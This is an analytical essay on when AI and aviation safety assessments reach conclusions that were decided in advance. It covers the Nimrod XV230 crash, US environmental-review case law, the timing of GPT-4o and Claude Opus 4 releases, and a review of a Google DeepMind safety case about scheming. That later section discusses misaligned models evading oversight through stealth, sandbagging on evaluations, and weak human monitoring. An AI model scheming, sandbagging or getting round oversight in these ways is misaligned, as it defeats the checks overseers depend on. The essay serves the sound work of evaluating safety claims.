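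On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later, the crew received warnings of fire and smoke, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. They made their last radio contact five minutes after that, and the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and touched a hot-air duct, in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no fire-suppression system. The government appointed Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and published *The Nimrod Review* on 28 October 2009.

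Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces Haddon-Cave's executive summary, which sets out who worked on the Nimrod safety case. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, produced the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team produced the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

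Most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. As Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains, they saw their task as documenting that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for gaps. They collected old design records and did little fresh analysis.

The Nimrod's thirty years of flying were weaker evidence of its safety than its assessors thought. BAE's predecessor fitted the permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989, and the RAF began to use the aircraft more heavily in the late 1990s, so much of the record predates the conditions that led to the fire. Even under constant conditions, by the rule of three, 30 years without a particular kind of accident shows only that the fleet has fewer than about one every ten years on average. The aircraft had also leaked fuel in the 1970s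 and 1980s, and people had come to regard the leaks as normal.

When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the risk of a fire around the hot-air duct. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems gave the misleading impression that the task was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. In his speech, he said the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint presentation on a warm afternoon.

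The people who should have caught this did not read the work properly. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical meeting and later signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. The project team did not read them carefully. It had a fairly junior person manage the safety case, and when it dealt with the remaining hazards itself, it rated H73 "Tolerable".

In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake-up call", but nobody worked out what it meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case. A dangerous failure in the system that H73 concerned made no difference to the conclusion, which is strong evidence that the conclusion had stopped depending on the facts.

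*Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's review, describes an earlier warning that was also dismissed. A 1998 report on the Nimrod fleet warned of too few staff, declining experience and a growing conflict between resources and demands. Notes of a meeting about the report describe it as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". Nobody seems to have asked for the same standard of evidence for the belief that the aircraft was safe.

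The same chapter blames much of the project team's inattention on pressure to save money. The logistics organisation above the team had a target to cut its costs by 20% in five years. One former senior officer said that by 2004 people who wanted promotion had to be on top of their budgets, whereas earlier they had to be on top of airworthiness. The target didn't require anyone to call the Nimrod safe, but finding a serious fault would have meant expensive work on an old aircraft that the RAF needed in two wars.

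There is no sign that anyone ordered a favourable safety case. Haddon-Cave blamed "incompetence, complacency and cynicism", and concluded that competent work would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the loss of XV230. So the people in charge might well have changed their minds if somebody had clearly shown them the danger. But their process was very unlikely to reveal it, and would probably have led them to approve a much more dangerous aircraft too.

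It is harder to say whether the safety case did more harm than having none. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* says the accident report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss. But the design faults were decades older than the safety case. The safety case made things worse if people would otherwise have kept looking for faults, and Haddon-Cave thought that military safety cases had lulled people into a false sense of security.

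BAE Systems apologised "unreservedly" in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures. The UK set up a Military Aviation Authority in April 2010. Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable when used properly. He recommended shorter ones, written within the armed forces with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. The name does not appear to have lasted. *MASSC Issue 3*, a later military manual, calls them safety cases and suggests starting from a claim that the aircraft is "acceptably safe" for a given operation.

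### When somebody competent argues back

Developers know more about their products than regulators do, as Kelly (2011) notes in a set of slides. This is a good reason to let developers write their own assessments. An outsider might take months to learn what a model's trainers already know about its odd behaviour. A developer's one-sidedness may also do no harm if a competent reviewer argues the other side before anyone decides.

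The Nimrod case complicates the first part of this reply. BAE Systems had the design records, but the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base knew how the aircraft behaved after decades of use. They had no part in drawing up the safety case, and very few knew it existed. A developer's knowledge helps only if the people who have it take part. At an AI company, the staff who watch for misuse every day may know more about how the safeguards fail than their designers do.

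The second part is right in principle. Suppose a developer argues for approval every time, so its submission is no evidence of whether the system is safe. If the reviewer approves 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, an approval still multiplies the odds of safety by 0.95/0.20, or almost 5. If the reviewer signs everything, the ratio is 1 and an approval leaves the odds unchanged. QinetiQ's signature can't have been much better evidence than that, because QinetiQ had not read the reports. The signature may have been worse than having no reviewer, because anyone who trusted it would have assumed that a real review had taken place.

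Even a skilled and determined reviewer depends on the evidence the developer hands over. If Tarn showed its reviewer only the fourth test, the reviewer could check the method, find nothing wrong, and reasonably treat the pass as three-to-one evidence that the model was safe. Given all four results, the same reviewer would conclude that the model was almost certainly unsafe.

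## Checking whether the decision came before the assessment

A company can leave failed tests out of a report, but it has more trouble hiding when it signed a contract, announced a launch or rewrote its policy. If it committed itself to a release before it finished testing, it can't have based that decision on the full results. American courts have long used this idea to judge whether government agencies took their environmental reviews seriously.

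### The test in environmental law

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before they take it. An agency often starts with a short environmental assessment. If the assessment finds significant effects, the agency must write a much longer impact statement. Otherwise it publishes a finding of no significant impact and can go ahead. The act doesn't require agencies to choose the least harmful option, so a review is only useful if officials do it while they can still change their minds.

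*Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, concerned a whale hunt. In 1995 the Makah, a tribe in Washington state that had stopped whaling in the 1920s, asked the federal government to help it get a quota of up to five gray whales a year from the International Whaling Commission. On 22 March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed a contract to propose the quota and help manage the hunt. NOAA promised an environmental assessment only in July 1997, after opponents complained that there wasn't one, and sent out a draft 28 days later. On 13 October it signed a second, similar contract. On 17 October it issued the final assessment, with a finding of no significant impact, and the commission met the next day.

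Two of the three judges ruled that the assessment came too late. An agency must complete its review before making an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources", and in their view NOAA had made one in March 1996. NOAA could have made its support conditional on the review finding no significant harm, but it didn't, so an unfavourable finding might have put it in breach of contract. The judges thought it "highly likely" that this had slanted the assessment. The assessment included a warning that withdrawing support would probably lead to a difficult controversy between the tribe and the United States.

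The judges ordered a new assessment. If the case came back, the agencies would have to prove they had done the work objectively. The judges openly wondered whether officials who had already promised their support could be trusted to do that. The government approved the hunt again, and in *Anderson v. Evans* the Ninth Circuit again found the environmental review inadequate.

Judge Andrew Kleinfeld dissented in the first case, and his objections apply to AI companies too. He argued that nobody had identified a mistake in the assessment, and that the contract didn't allow anyone to hunt whales, because the commission had to approve a quota and NOAA then had to issue regulations. He also warned that if courts treated written signs of a preference as proof of bias, officials would stop writing them down. They would rely on "winks and nods" instead, and pick authors who would reliably reach the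 conclusion they wanted.

The Tenth Circuit (2010), the appeals court for New Mexico and several nearby states, set out a strict version of the test in a case about a wildlife agency's plan to release captive-bred falcons. The judges held that an agency predetermines a result only if it irreversibly commits itself to a plan that depends on the review coming out a certain way. It may prefer one option and may plan and negotiate around it. E-mails in which an agency biologist called the plan "a done deal" didn't count, because the biologist had no power to bind the agency. The agency's grant agreement with the group that bred the falcons didn't show predetermination either, because it provided for some work even if the agency dropped the plan.

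The judges compared this with an earlier highway case, in which a contract required the contractor who wrote the environmental assessment to deliver a finding of no significant impact by a set date. The court had treated that requirement as prejudging the issue. In another case, the court had accepted a series of Air Force agreements with the German defence ministry because they were either signed after the review or would take effect only after it.

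Courts also disagree about which evidence to examine. The Fourth Circuit, another appeals court, generally reads only the review itself. It reasons that an agency justifying a decision it has already made will leave gaps in its analysis, and that searching officials' e-mails would discourage frank debate. The Tenth Circuit replied that a review can look sound even when the agency had already bound itself to an outcome. The Tenth Circuit's approach seems better for AI, because the invented company Tarn could have published the same report whether or not its managers had fixed the answer in advance. Reading the report more closely would not have revealed which was true.

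Challengers now have a harder time in court. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on the scope and content of their reviews. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner's *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)* puts the agencies' success rate in the appeals courts at 71% for the whole year and 92% for rulings after that decision. The whale and falcon rulings both cited regulations written by a White House council, which has since rescinded them, as Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025) notes. But the Supreme Court's case was about how far an agency must trace the effects of a railway, not about timing.

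### Putting the events in order

No such rule binds AI companies, but a reader can use the same method and be less strict than a court. Judges reasonably demand proof of a binding commitment because they are deciding whether to cancel a government decision. A reader is only deciding how much to trust a company's verdict, so an e-mail calling a launch "a done deal" is decent evidence, even if its author couldn't commit the company to it.

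The reader first lists the dates on which the company finished the final version of the model, started and ended its tests, announced or promised a launch, changed its policy, approved the release and published its assessment. For each date, the reader then asks what result would still have been bad enough to stop the release at that point, who could have acted on it, and what they would have lost by doing so.

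The clearest warning sign is an approval given before the tests ended. If the tests ended before the final version existed, they are evidence about a slightly different model, and the company has to explain why the difference is unimportant. If the company changed its policy between the tests and the approval, the model may not have passed under the old policy. If the company publishes its assessment only after the release, outsiders can't raise objections to it before the model is out.

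The cost of stopping matters because very little is strictly irreversible before a launch. Even NOAA could have broken its contract. Suppose that announcing a date adds $200 million to what Tarn would lose by backing out. If Tarn weighed this against the $1 trillion that a catastrophe would cost the world, it would accept only 0.02 percentage points more risk. If it considered only its shareholders, who can lose at most $50 billion, the increase would be 0.4 points, which is most of the 0.5% limit in the earlier example.

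Outsiders can usually date only the announcement, the policy changes and the publication. A company knows the other dates and could publish them in a short table without revealing anything dangerous. It can also check its own promises. Anthropic's policy in force in May 2025 required its Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. A similar check might have caught NOAA's unconditional promise.

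### GPT-4o and the shorter tests of 2025

The May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders set the launch date, and some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet it. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

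| When (2024) | What happened | What could still have stopped the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Outside red-teamers started on early versions | Any serious finding, at fairly low cost |
| April | Testers and company leaders agreed on a fallback plan | An alarming result, but only for the newest version |
| Before the framework tests | Employees received party invitations | The same, with some embarrassment |
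| One week in spring | Staff ran the framework tests | The same, if advisers could study the results in time |
| May | OpenAI launched the model | Only a withdrawal |
| Late June | The reported period of outside red-teaming ended | Only a withdrawal, or limits on features |
| 8 August | OpenAI published the system card | The same |

The fallback plan is the most important entry. If the tests had turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would have launched an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. So OpenAI had fixed the launch date but, at least on paper, not the model. This is quite a good arrangement, and a court that followed the Tenth Circuit would surely not call it predetermination. Planning a launch does not commit a company to it, and a launch party costs little to cancel. A company that booked nothing until its tests were over would waste weeks after every good result.

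The stronger criticism is that the tests had little chance of changing anything. Staff squeezed them into a single week and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. Suppose a full round of testing would catch a dangerous model 90% of the time and a rushed round only 50% of the time, and a safe model would pass either round 95% of the time. Passing would then multiply the odds that the model is safe by 9.5 (0.95/0.10) in the full round but only 1.9 (0.95/0.50) in the rushed one. The decision could be open in both cases, but the rushed tests would give the people making it much less evidence.

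OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of its preparedness team said that the team had done dry runs and that a week was enough to complete the tests, but that this was "not the best way to do it". The company promised to allow more time in future.

OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) about three months after the model's May launch. It reports that more than 100 outside red-teamers tested successive versions of the model from early March to late June. The work done after May could not have informed the launch, but it could still have affected the multimedia features that OpenAI had held back for further safety work. Holding those features back was a sensible way to keep part of the decision open.

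The complaint came up again a year later, when TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report. In it, eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had "just days" for tests that had once taken several months. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the process had become less thorough and had fewer resources. Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

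METR had three weeks, rather than "just days", with OpenAI's o3 before its release that April, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest*. But METR called this a relatively short time. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR says it used only simple software around the model and expects that more effort would have produced higher scores. OpenAI denied that it had compromised on safety.

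It is unclear whether testers now have more time. Apollo Research had only three days to test Astra in 2026. But OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. If that is true, a launch can now be delayed for safety reasons, which the plan for GPT-4o did not allow.

### Anthropic's edits before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic relaxed its policy's ASL-3 security requirements on 14 May 2025 and released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections on 22 May. Under the earlier policy, ASL-3 security did not have to prevent theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Sophisticated insiders include employees with access to systems that process the model's weights, who could be a large share of the technical staff.

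Anthropic called the revision minor, arguing that theft of the weights contributes little to the main danger ASL-3 is meant to address, which is amateurs getting help with weapons. This argument has some merit, because an amateur is unlikely to recruit an Anthropic engineer. But someone else might steal the weights for profit and pass them on, and amateurs could then use the model without filters.

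The timing matters because, if Anthropic fell short, the policy required interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If the company couldn't find any, it would have had to withdraw the model or, for a failure of security, delete the weights. So if its security did not meet the old wording in early May, the edit removed a serious obstacle eight days before the launch; otherwise, it made no difference to the release. The public dates fit both explanations, but a security assessment against the old wording, dated before 14 May, would settle the question.

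The timing of another policy change makes it look less suspicious. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the next level of protection, by the time a model reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Opus 4 without doing so. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. It later added that its current policy does set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answers that the original promise also covered tests to give early warning of those thresholds, which were still missing. The revision removed a condition that Opus 4 would otherwise have failed, but Anthropic made it seven months before the launch, so it is much weaker evidence that the policy was edited for the sake of Opus 4.

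One decision about Opus 4 clearly came before the evidence was complete. *Activating ASL-3 protections* says that Anthropic "proactively decided" to launch the model with the stronger ASL-3 safeguards before it was sure the model needed them. This cautious decision probably made the tests more honest, since staff no longer had to show that the model was below the ASL-3 threshold to get it released, although they still had to rule out the need for ASL-4.

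Companies should change their policies as they learn more, and Obsolete accepts this. A framework from 2023 would be a poor guide to the models of 2026. Anthropic also objected that it can't change its policy at will, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the board could have the same interest in a launch as the people proposing the change. A company could apply a stricter rule immediately, but a looser one only to models it has not yet started to test. It would still keep most of its freedom to revise its policy as it learns.

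Since then, Anthropic has kept publishing marked-up versions of most changes, so outsiders can at least see what changed and when. In April 2026 it gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers. Timing is still a concern, however. Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026, 80 days before it published the risk report that relied on the new wording. That gap is longer than eight days, but contractors had been using Mythos Preview in April, so the company already knew a good deal about what its strongest models could do.

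### Whether companies ever say no

If a company has approved every model it ever assessed, the models may all have been safe, or the assessments may never have been able to stop a release. How suspicious this is depends on how many of the models an honest process would have refused. If a company has approved ten models in a row and each had a 5% chance of warranting refusal, an honest process would approve all ten about 60% of the time, so the record is little evidence that the decisions were fixed in advance. If each had a 30% chance, an honest process would approve all ten less than 3% of the time. An unbroken run of approvals was therefore weak evidence of fixed decisions when models were far from the thresholds, and becomes stronger evidence as they get close.

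A good company may refuse few releases at the last step because it has already fixed or abandoned dangerous models without telling anyone. A company that decides on release in advance will still delay some models because of bugs or a shortage of computing power, and may call these safety delays. If it does so for 10% of its models, and an honest company delays 30%, an unexplained delay triples the odds that the company is honest. A delay that follows from a published test result is much stronger evidence.

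By that standard, the best recent example is OpenAI's announcement in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra. The company accepted this finding from its tests and experts although it brought burdensome duties that applied before the model's release. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra may be just as good an example, but OpenAI has said less about which standards the model failed to meet.

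Anthropic's clearest restriction is holding its Mythos models back from general release. Evidence about their hacking abilities apparently mattered, but Anthropic did not base the decision on a formal threshold. The ASL-3 safeguards on Opus 4 also depended partly on evidence, but they limited what users could do without stopping the release.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Both steps put a company with close competitors at a disadvantage, so they are evidence that its leaders are willing to stop.

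The training delay and the pause on releases are weaker evidence that Anthropic's risk assessments can make it stop. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. The August risk report had favoured going ahead, and its findings could not have blocked a release automatically in any case. Anthropic had added a sentence to its policy in April clarifying that it may pause whenever it thinks fit, and it seems to have used that freedom. The pause on releases is more closely connected to the evidence, because the August report described an eleven-month failure of the filters and outside testers kept finding ways past them.

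If Anthropic says only that a pause will end when its filters "improve", it can end the pause whenever it likes. It would be much more informative to say in advance which attacks the filters have to withstand and who will test them. Outsiders could then see whether Anthropic continued the pause after a failed test.

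## Testing the argument from the published text

Readers usually can't see a company's contracts or internal messages, so they can rarely prove when it decided to approve a model. But they can test whether the published argument supports its conclusion. If it doesn't, the company must have had some other reason for the approval. That could be confidential evidence, haste or a decision it had already made, and readers can rarely tell which from the text alone. They can still use the argument's weak points to decide what to ask the company.

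Testing the argument takes six steps. The reader writes down exactly what the company claims, draws the argument as a diagram of claims and evidence, and finds the claims that everything else depends on. The reader then lists specific doubts, asks which result would have changed the conclusion, and writes the best case against that conclusion.

### Assurance 2.0 and the search for doubts

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out a stricter way to write and examine safety cases. A safety case still uses the familiar diagram of claims and evidence, but at each step the smaller claims should together guarantee the one above. If a company splits "the model is safe" into "it can't help with weapons" and "it can't hack", the step fails unless the company also shows that the model can't cause harm in any other way. Readers can easily miss such a gap in ordinary prose.

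The evidence must also distinguish a claim from its opposite, which is the idea behind likelihood ratios. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a tool that decides whether software has passed a test. Engineers validated the tool extensively, but on the previous version of the software, and the requirements have changed slightly since. This validation does not show how the tool handles the changed requirements.

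A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would break a step in the argument. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak to support the claim, as with the tool. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. Barrett, Fox and colleagues mark a claim as either "unsupported" or "false" when a doubt about it survives investigation. The difference matters when a reader reports the result, because an unsupported claim may still be true. Under Assurance 2.0, an author may leave a doubt in place only after examining it and deciding that it would not change the conclusion.

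The engineer Nancy Leveson advises reviewers to try to show that a system is not safe to use. *All we can do is find problems* (2020), a report on one of her talks, explains that analysis can find problems in a system but can't prove that there are none. A reviewer therefore can't confirm that a system is safe, but can find dangers, and learns something even when a serious search finds none.

AI can help produce the list of doubts. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses a collection of 171 AI-generated doubts, called defeaters, about two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's particle collider. People had judged the quality of each defeater individually. A long list is of little use until someone works out which doubts would change the decision.

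### What Google DeepMind claimed

In April 2026, Barrett and colleagues published a review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, working almost entirely from public documents. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft. Bloomfield co-wrote the review, which used Assurance 2.0, so the review's favourable view of the method is not independent.

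The safety case is about scheming, which means a model's secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, argue that current models are not capable enough to cause severe harm this way. If they are right, the company doesn't need to prove that the models have the right aims, which would be much harder. The argument has a simple structure:

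- Main claim: the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned.
  - Premise: to cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness. The support is an analysis of the threat.
  - Finding: the model lacks at least one of these. The support is 16 tests, five of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

"Top human-level" means the 95th percentile of human ability. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, and its ability to use that knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed two stealth tests and two situational awareness tests.

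The reviewers had trouble with the first step, stating the claim exactly, because the safety case does not define "severe harm". In another paper, Google DeepMind says that society should decide which harms count as severe. That is reasonable, but without a definition nobody can say what would prove the claim wrong. The reviewers therefore had to define severe harm themselves, as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

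The abstract and the diagram also word the claim differently. The abstract says a model that fails the tests is "almost certainly" incapable of severe harm "via scheming". The main claim in the diagram omits both qualifications. Without "via scheming", it also covers harm from a misaligned model that hides nothing. The reviewers understood that Google DeepMind deliberately worded it broadly because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The broader wording makes the claim depend even more on oversight.

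The scope of the claim is also unclear. The paper refers to "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. It doesn't specify whether "the model" includes the tools and memory that staff might connect to it. The safety case is also meant to cover the model's immediate successors. But developers want to improve situational awareness because it makes products more useful, so a company's ordinary work could make its safety case out of date.

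The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on a release. They suggested fourteen purposes it might have served, from supporting that decision to heading off regulation. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available but still lacked a model card. The safety case came out in May. The tests used a version of the model from March, so Google DeepMind may have had some results before the release, but the published dates don't show whether it did.

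### The premise that everything rests on

The argument is valid, because if severe harm requires both abilities and the model lacks one of them, the model can't cause that harm. Any doubt must be about the premise or the finding, and the two are not equally important.

Suppose a reader is 90% confident in what each group of tests shows, and 80% confident that severe harm requires both abilities. The finding holds if either group is right, so if their errors are independent, the reader can be 99% confident in it and 0.80 × 0.99, or about 79%, confident in the whole argument. Better tests that raised the 90% to 99% would increase this only to about 80%. Confidence in the argument can't exceed confidence in the premise that severe harm requires both abilities, and more tests of the model's abilities would not strengthen that premise.

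The premise in turn depends on a claim by Phuong and colleagues that oversight of employees has historically been enough to stop all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over a company. An AI under similar oversight would therefore need top human-level stealth. Google DeepMind's diagram labels the support for this as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph, with no worked examples or case studies, and called it an intuitive analogy.

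They then looked for counter-examples. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after releasing faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. In both cases, the damage required no stealth because ordinary checks had failed.

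Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so it doesn't strictly count. CrowdStrike's update does, and one example is enough to disprove the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. But both incidents were accidents, so Google DeepMind could reply that it was talking about deliberate harm, and that companies are better at catching saboteurs than mistakes. That may be true, but the company would need evidence for it. The counter-examples are therefore strong evidence against the broad claim in the diagram and weaker evidence against the narrower claim about scheming.

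The reviewers also read the papers that Google DeepMind cites. One of the two cited to support the need for situational awareness also discusses ways a model can go wrong without it, such as learning the wrong goal. Checking citations like this takes a few hours and doesn't require inside access.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) later built the safety case into a new one for an invented robotics company. They withdrew the premise about oversight that they had taken from the earlier case.

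### What the tests could have shown

Google DeepMind did say which results would invalidate the safety case. A model would have to pass at least nine of the eleven situational awareness tests and at least four of the five stealth tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro was well below both limits. Phuong and colleagues concede that the exact limits are "somewhat arbitrary", but they checked the effect of making individual tests easier or harder to pass. The best models' totals changed by only one test in each group, and the conclusion stayed the same.

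The paper does well on the test for a predetermined conclusion, because scores beyond its stated limits would have changed the verdict, at least in principle. But the limits and the scores appeared in the same paper, so a reader can't confirm that the researchers chose the limits before seeing the scores.

The limits are also less demanding than they look. Barrett and colleagues found that nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one pattern, so there were only about three distinct tests. A model that was bad at that kind of task could pass at most two tests, so it could never reach nine, even if it was very aware of its situation in other ways. On stealth, the reviewers thought that only two of the five tests gave meaningful support to Google DeepMind's claim, and that two others were weak evidence against it. The human comparison groups were small, with only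 five people in two of the tests.

Overall, the reviewers gave both groups of tests the same ratings:

| Ability | Narrow claim | Support | Broad claim | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | The model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on these tasks | Moderate | It lacks the stealth that would matter in real use | Weak |
| Situational awareness | The model does not reliably show the behaviour these tasks measure | Moderate | It lacks the basic awareness that would matter in real use | Weak |

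The safety case needs the broad claims, which the reviewers doubt partly because a model might have failed the awareness tests through poor tool use rather than a lack of awareness. Phuong and colleagues partly answer this objection. When they told models about the relevant features of their situation, success rates rose dramatically, so poor tool use can't have been the main obstacle. But this result creates another problem for the safety case, because a model's lack of awareness offers less protection wherever the model receives the same information in normal use.

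The reviewers' final list contains twenty defeaters, ten of which Google DeepMind had already noted. The reviewers objected that the company neither estimated the remaining risks from those ten nor explained why it accepted them. For example, Phuong and colleagues acknowledge that they took no measures against sandbagging, which could make the results of both groups of tests wrong at once. They then conclude that current models don't pose severe risks from scheming.

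The reviewers first read the paper separately and wrote down their doubts, which already included many of the points they later developed. Those with more experience in AI, AI testing and safety engineering found more. A few informed readers could therefore probably get much of the benefit of such a review in days, although developing counter-examples and studying individual tests took longer.

### Three counter-cases

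Bloomfield and Rushby define a counter-case as a full argument that the main claim is false. Barrett and colleagues attempted the easier task of showing that Google DeepMind had not justified its conclusion. They wrote three arguments for this, and did not try to show that severe harm would occur.

The first combines six arguments against relying on the tests, including sandbagging, the narrow range of tests and the lack of other kinds of evidence. It also includes the objection that tests record what a model did, whereas the safety case needs to establish what it could not do. The reviewers consider any one of the six sufficient if it is strong enough.

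In the second counter-case, they argue that Google DeepMind has not justified its reliance on human oversight. The paper doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can step in or who can shut the model down. AI systems can also work faster than employees and produce more than people can check. Reviewers get tired or come to trust a system too much. Google DeepMind had raised some of these doubts itself.

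The third counter-case is that test results are not enough without evidence about the organisation. The company would also need to show that it controls changes to the model, protects its testing software from interference, gives someone the authority to stop a release, and has competent staff who can report problems without being blamed.

The second counter-case weakens the argument most because it challenges the premise that limits confidence in everything else. Google DeepMind also has a clear way to respond to it, by publishing evidence of how well its reviewers and monitors perform. The third applies to almost any safety case that consists mainly of test results, so it is less informative about this one.

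Reviewers who set out to show that a system is unsafe can also decide their conclusion in advance. If they would have rejected any safety case a company could realistically write, their rejection is uninformative too. Readers should therefore focus more on the particular objections than on the overall verdict, and ask the reviewers what evidence would have satisfied them. Barrett and colleagues do give a long list of what developers should provide.

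They also called the safety case's structure clear and its tests thoughtful, commended Google DeepMind for making the tests public, and judged the case unusually explicit compared with most public arguments for releasing a frontier model. They could not have written most of their criticisms without that openness. They attributed the case's gaps to the state of the field.

The reviewers applied the standards they thought appropriate for a release decision, which may be unfair to a research exercise. Phuong and colleagues call their argument a template and presented it at an academic conference, and a research paper doesn't need a complete list of hazards. But Google DeepMind cited the paper in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the company relied on the paper to tell the public that the model was safe, readers can fairly hold the paper to the standards for a release decision for that purpose.

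### Whether methods from aviation and nuclear power suit AI

Barrett and colleagues expected documents that are normal in other safety-critical industries, such as a log of hazards, numerical limits on risk and an analysis of how bad a failure would be. Safety engineers and AI researchers disagree about how much of this makes sense for frontier AI.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument. Safety cases for AI tend to be written after development and argue that a model is safe because it did nothing dangerous in tests. Leveson, in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, also lists starting too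 late among the reasons safety work is often not worth its cost. Feakins and colleagues add that if developers don't adopt the methods of other industries, they can't cite those industries' experience to justify using safety cases.

The comparison with engines is limited because engineers know much more about which design decisions keep an engine from failing than anyone yet knows about which training decisions keep a model from scheming. AI companies therefore have to rely more on tests. Feakins and colleagues accept that many numerical methods may not work for frontier AI, and that it will probably be hard to prove mathematically how such complex systems behave.

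According to Barrett and colleagues, industries where failure could cause severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, a company would need about three billion independent trials without a failure to show this by testing alone. Phuong and colleagues ran each test 50 times per model, so even a model that never succeeded could have a true success rate as high as about 6%. No realistic amount of extra testing would bring that figure down to one in a billion. A company would need a different kind of evidence, or regulators would have to accept a much lower standard for AI and say so openly.

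Feakins and colleagues discuss a different objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases are bad for people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. They share his worry about documents that only confirm what everyone had already decided, a problem safety engineers call "paper safety".

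The simpler practices carry over much better than the numerical ones. A company doesn't need a theory of how its model works to define "severe harm", say who will use the model, keep a list of known hazards or explain why it accepts a remaining doubt. Most of the gaps the reviewers found in the published case were of this kind, so the dispute over aviation's methods affects their findings less than it might seem.

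### Warning signs in the text

A safety case can be too coherent because its authors left out whatever didn't fit. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues call this "pathological coherence" and suggest questions for detecting it, such as whether the authors took other explanations seriously and represented experts who disagreed. Several of the signs below come from those questions, and the rest come from the review and other risk assessments.

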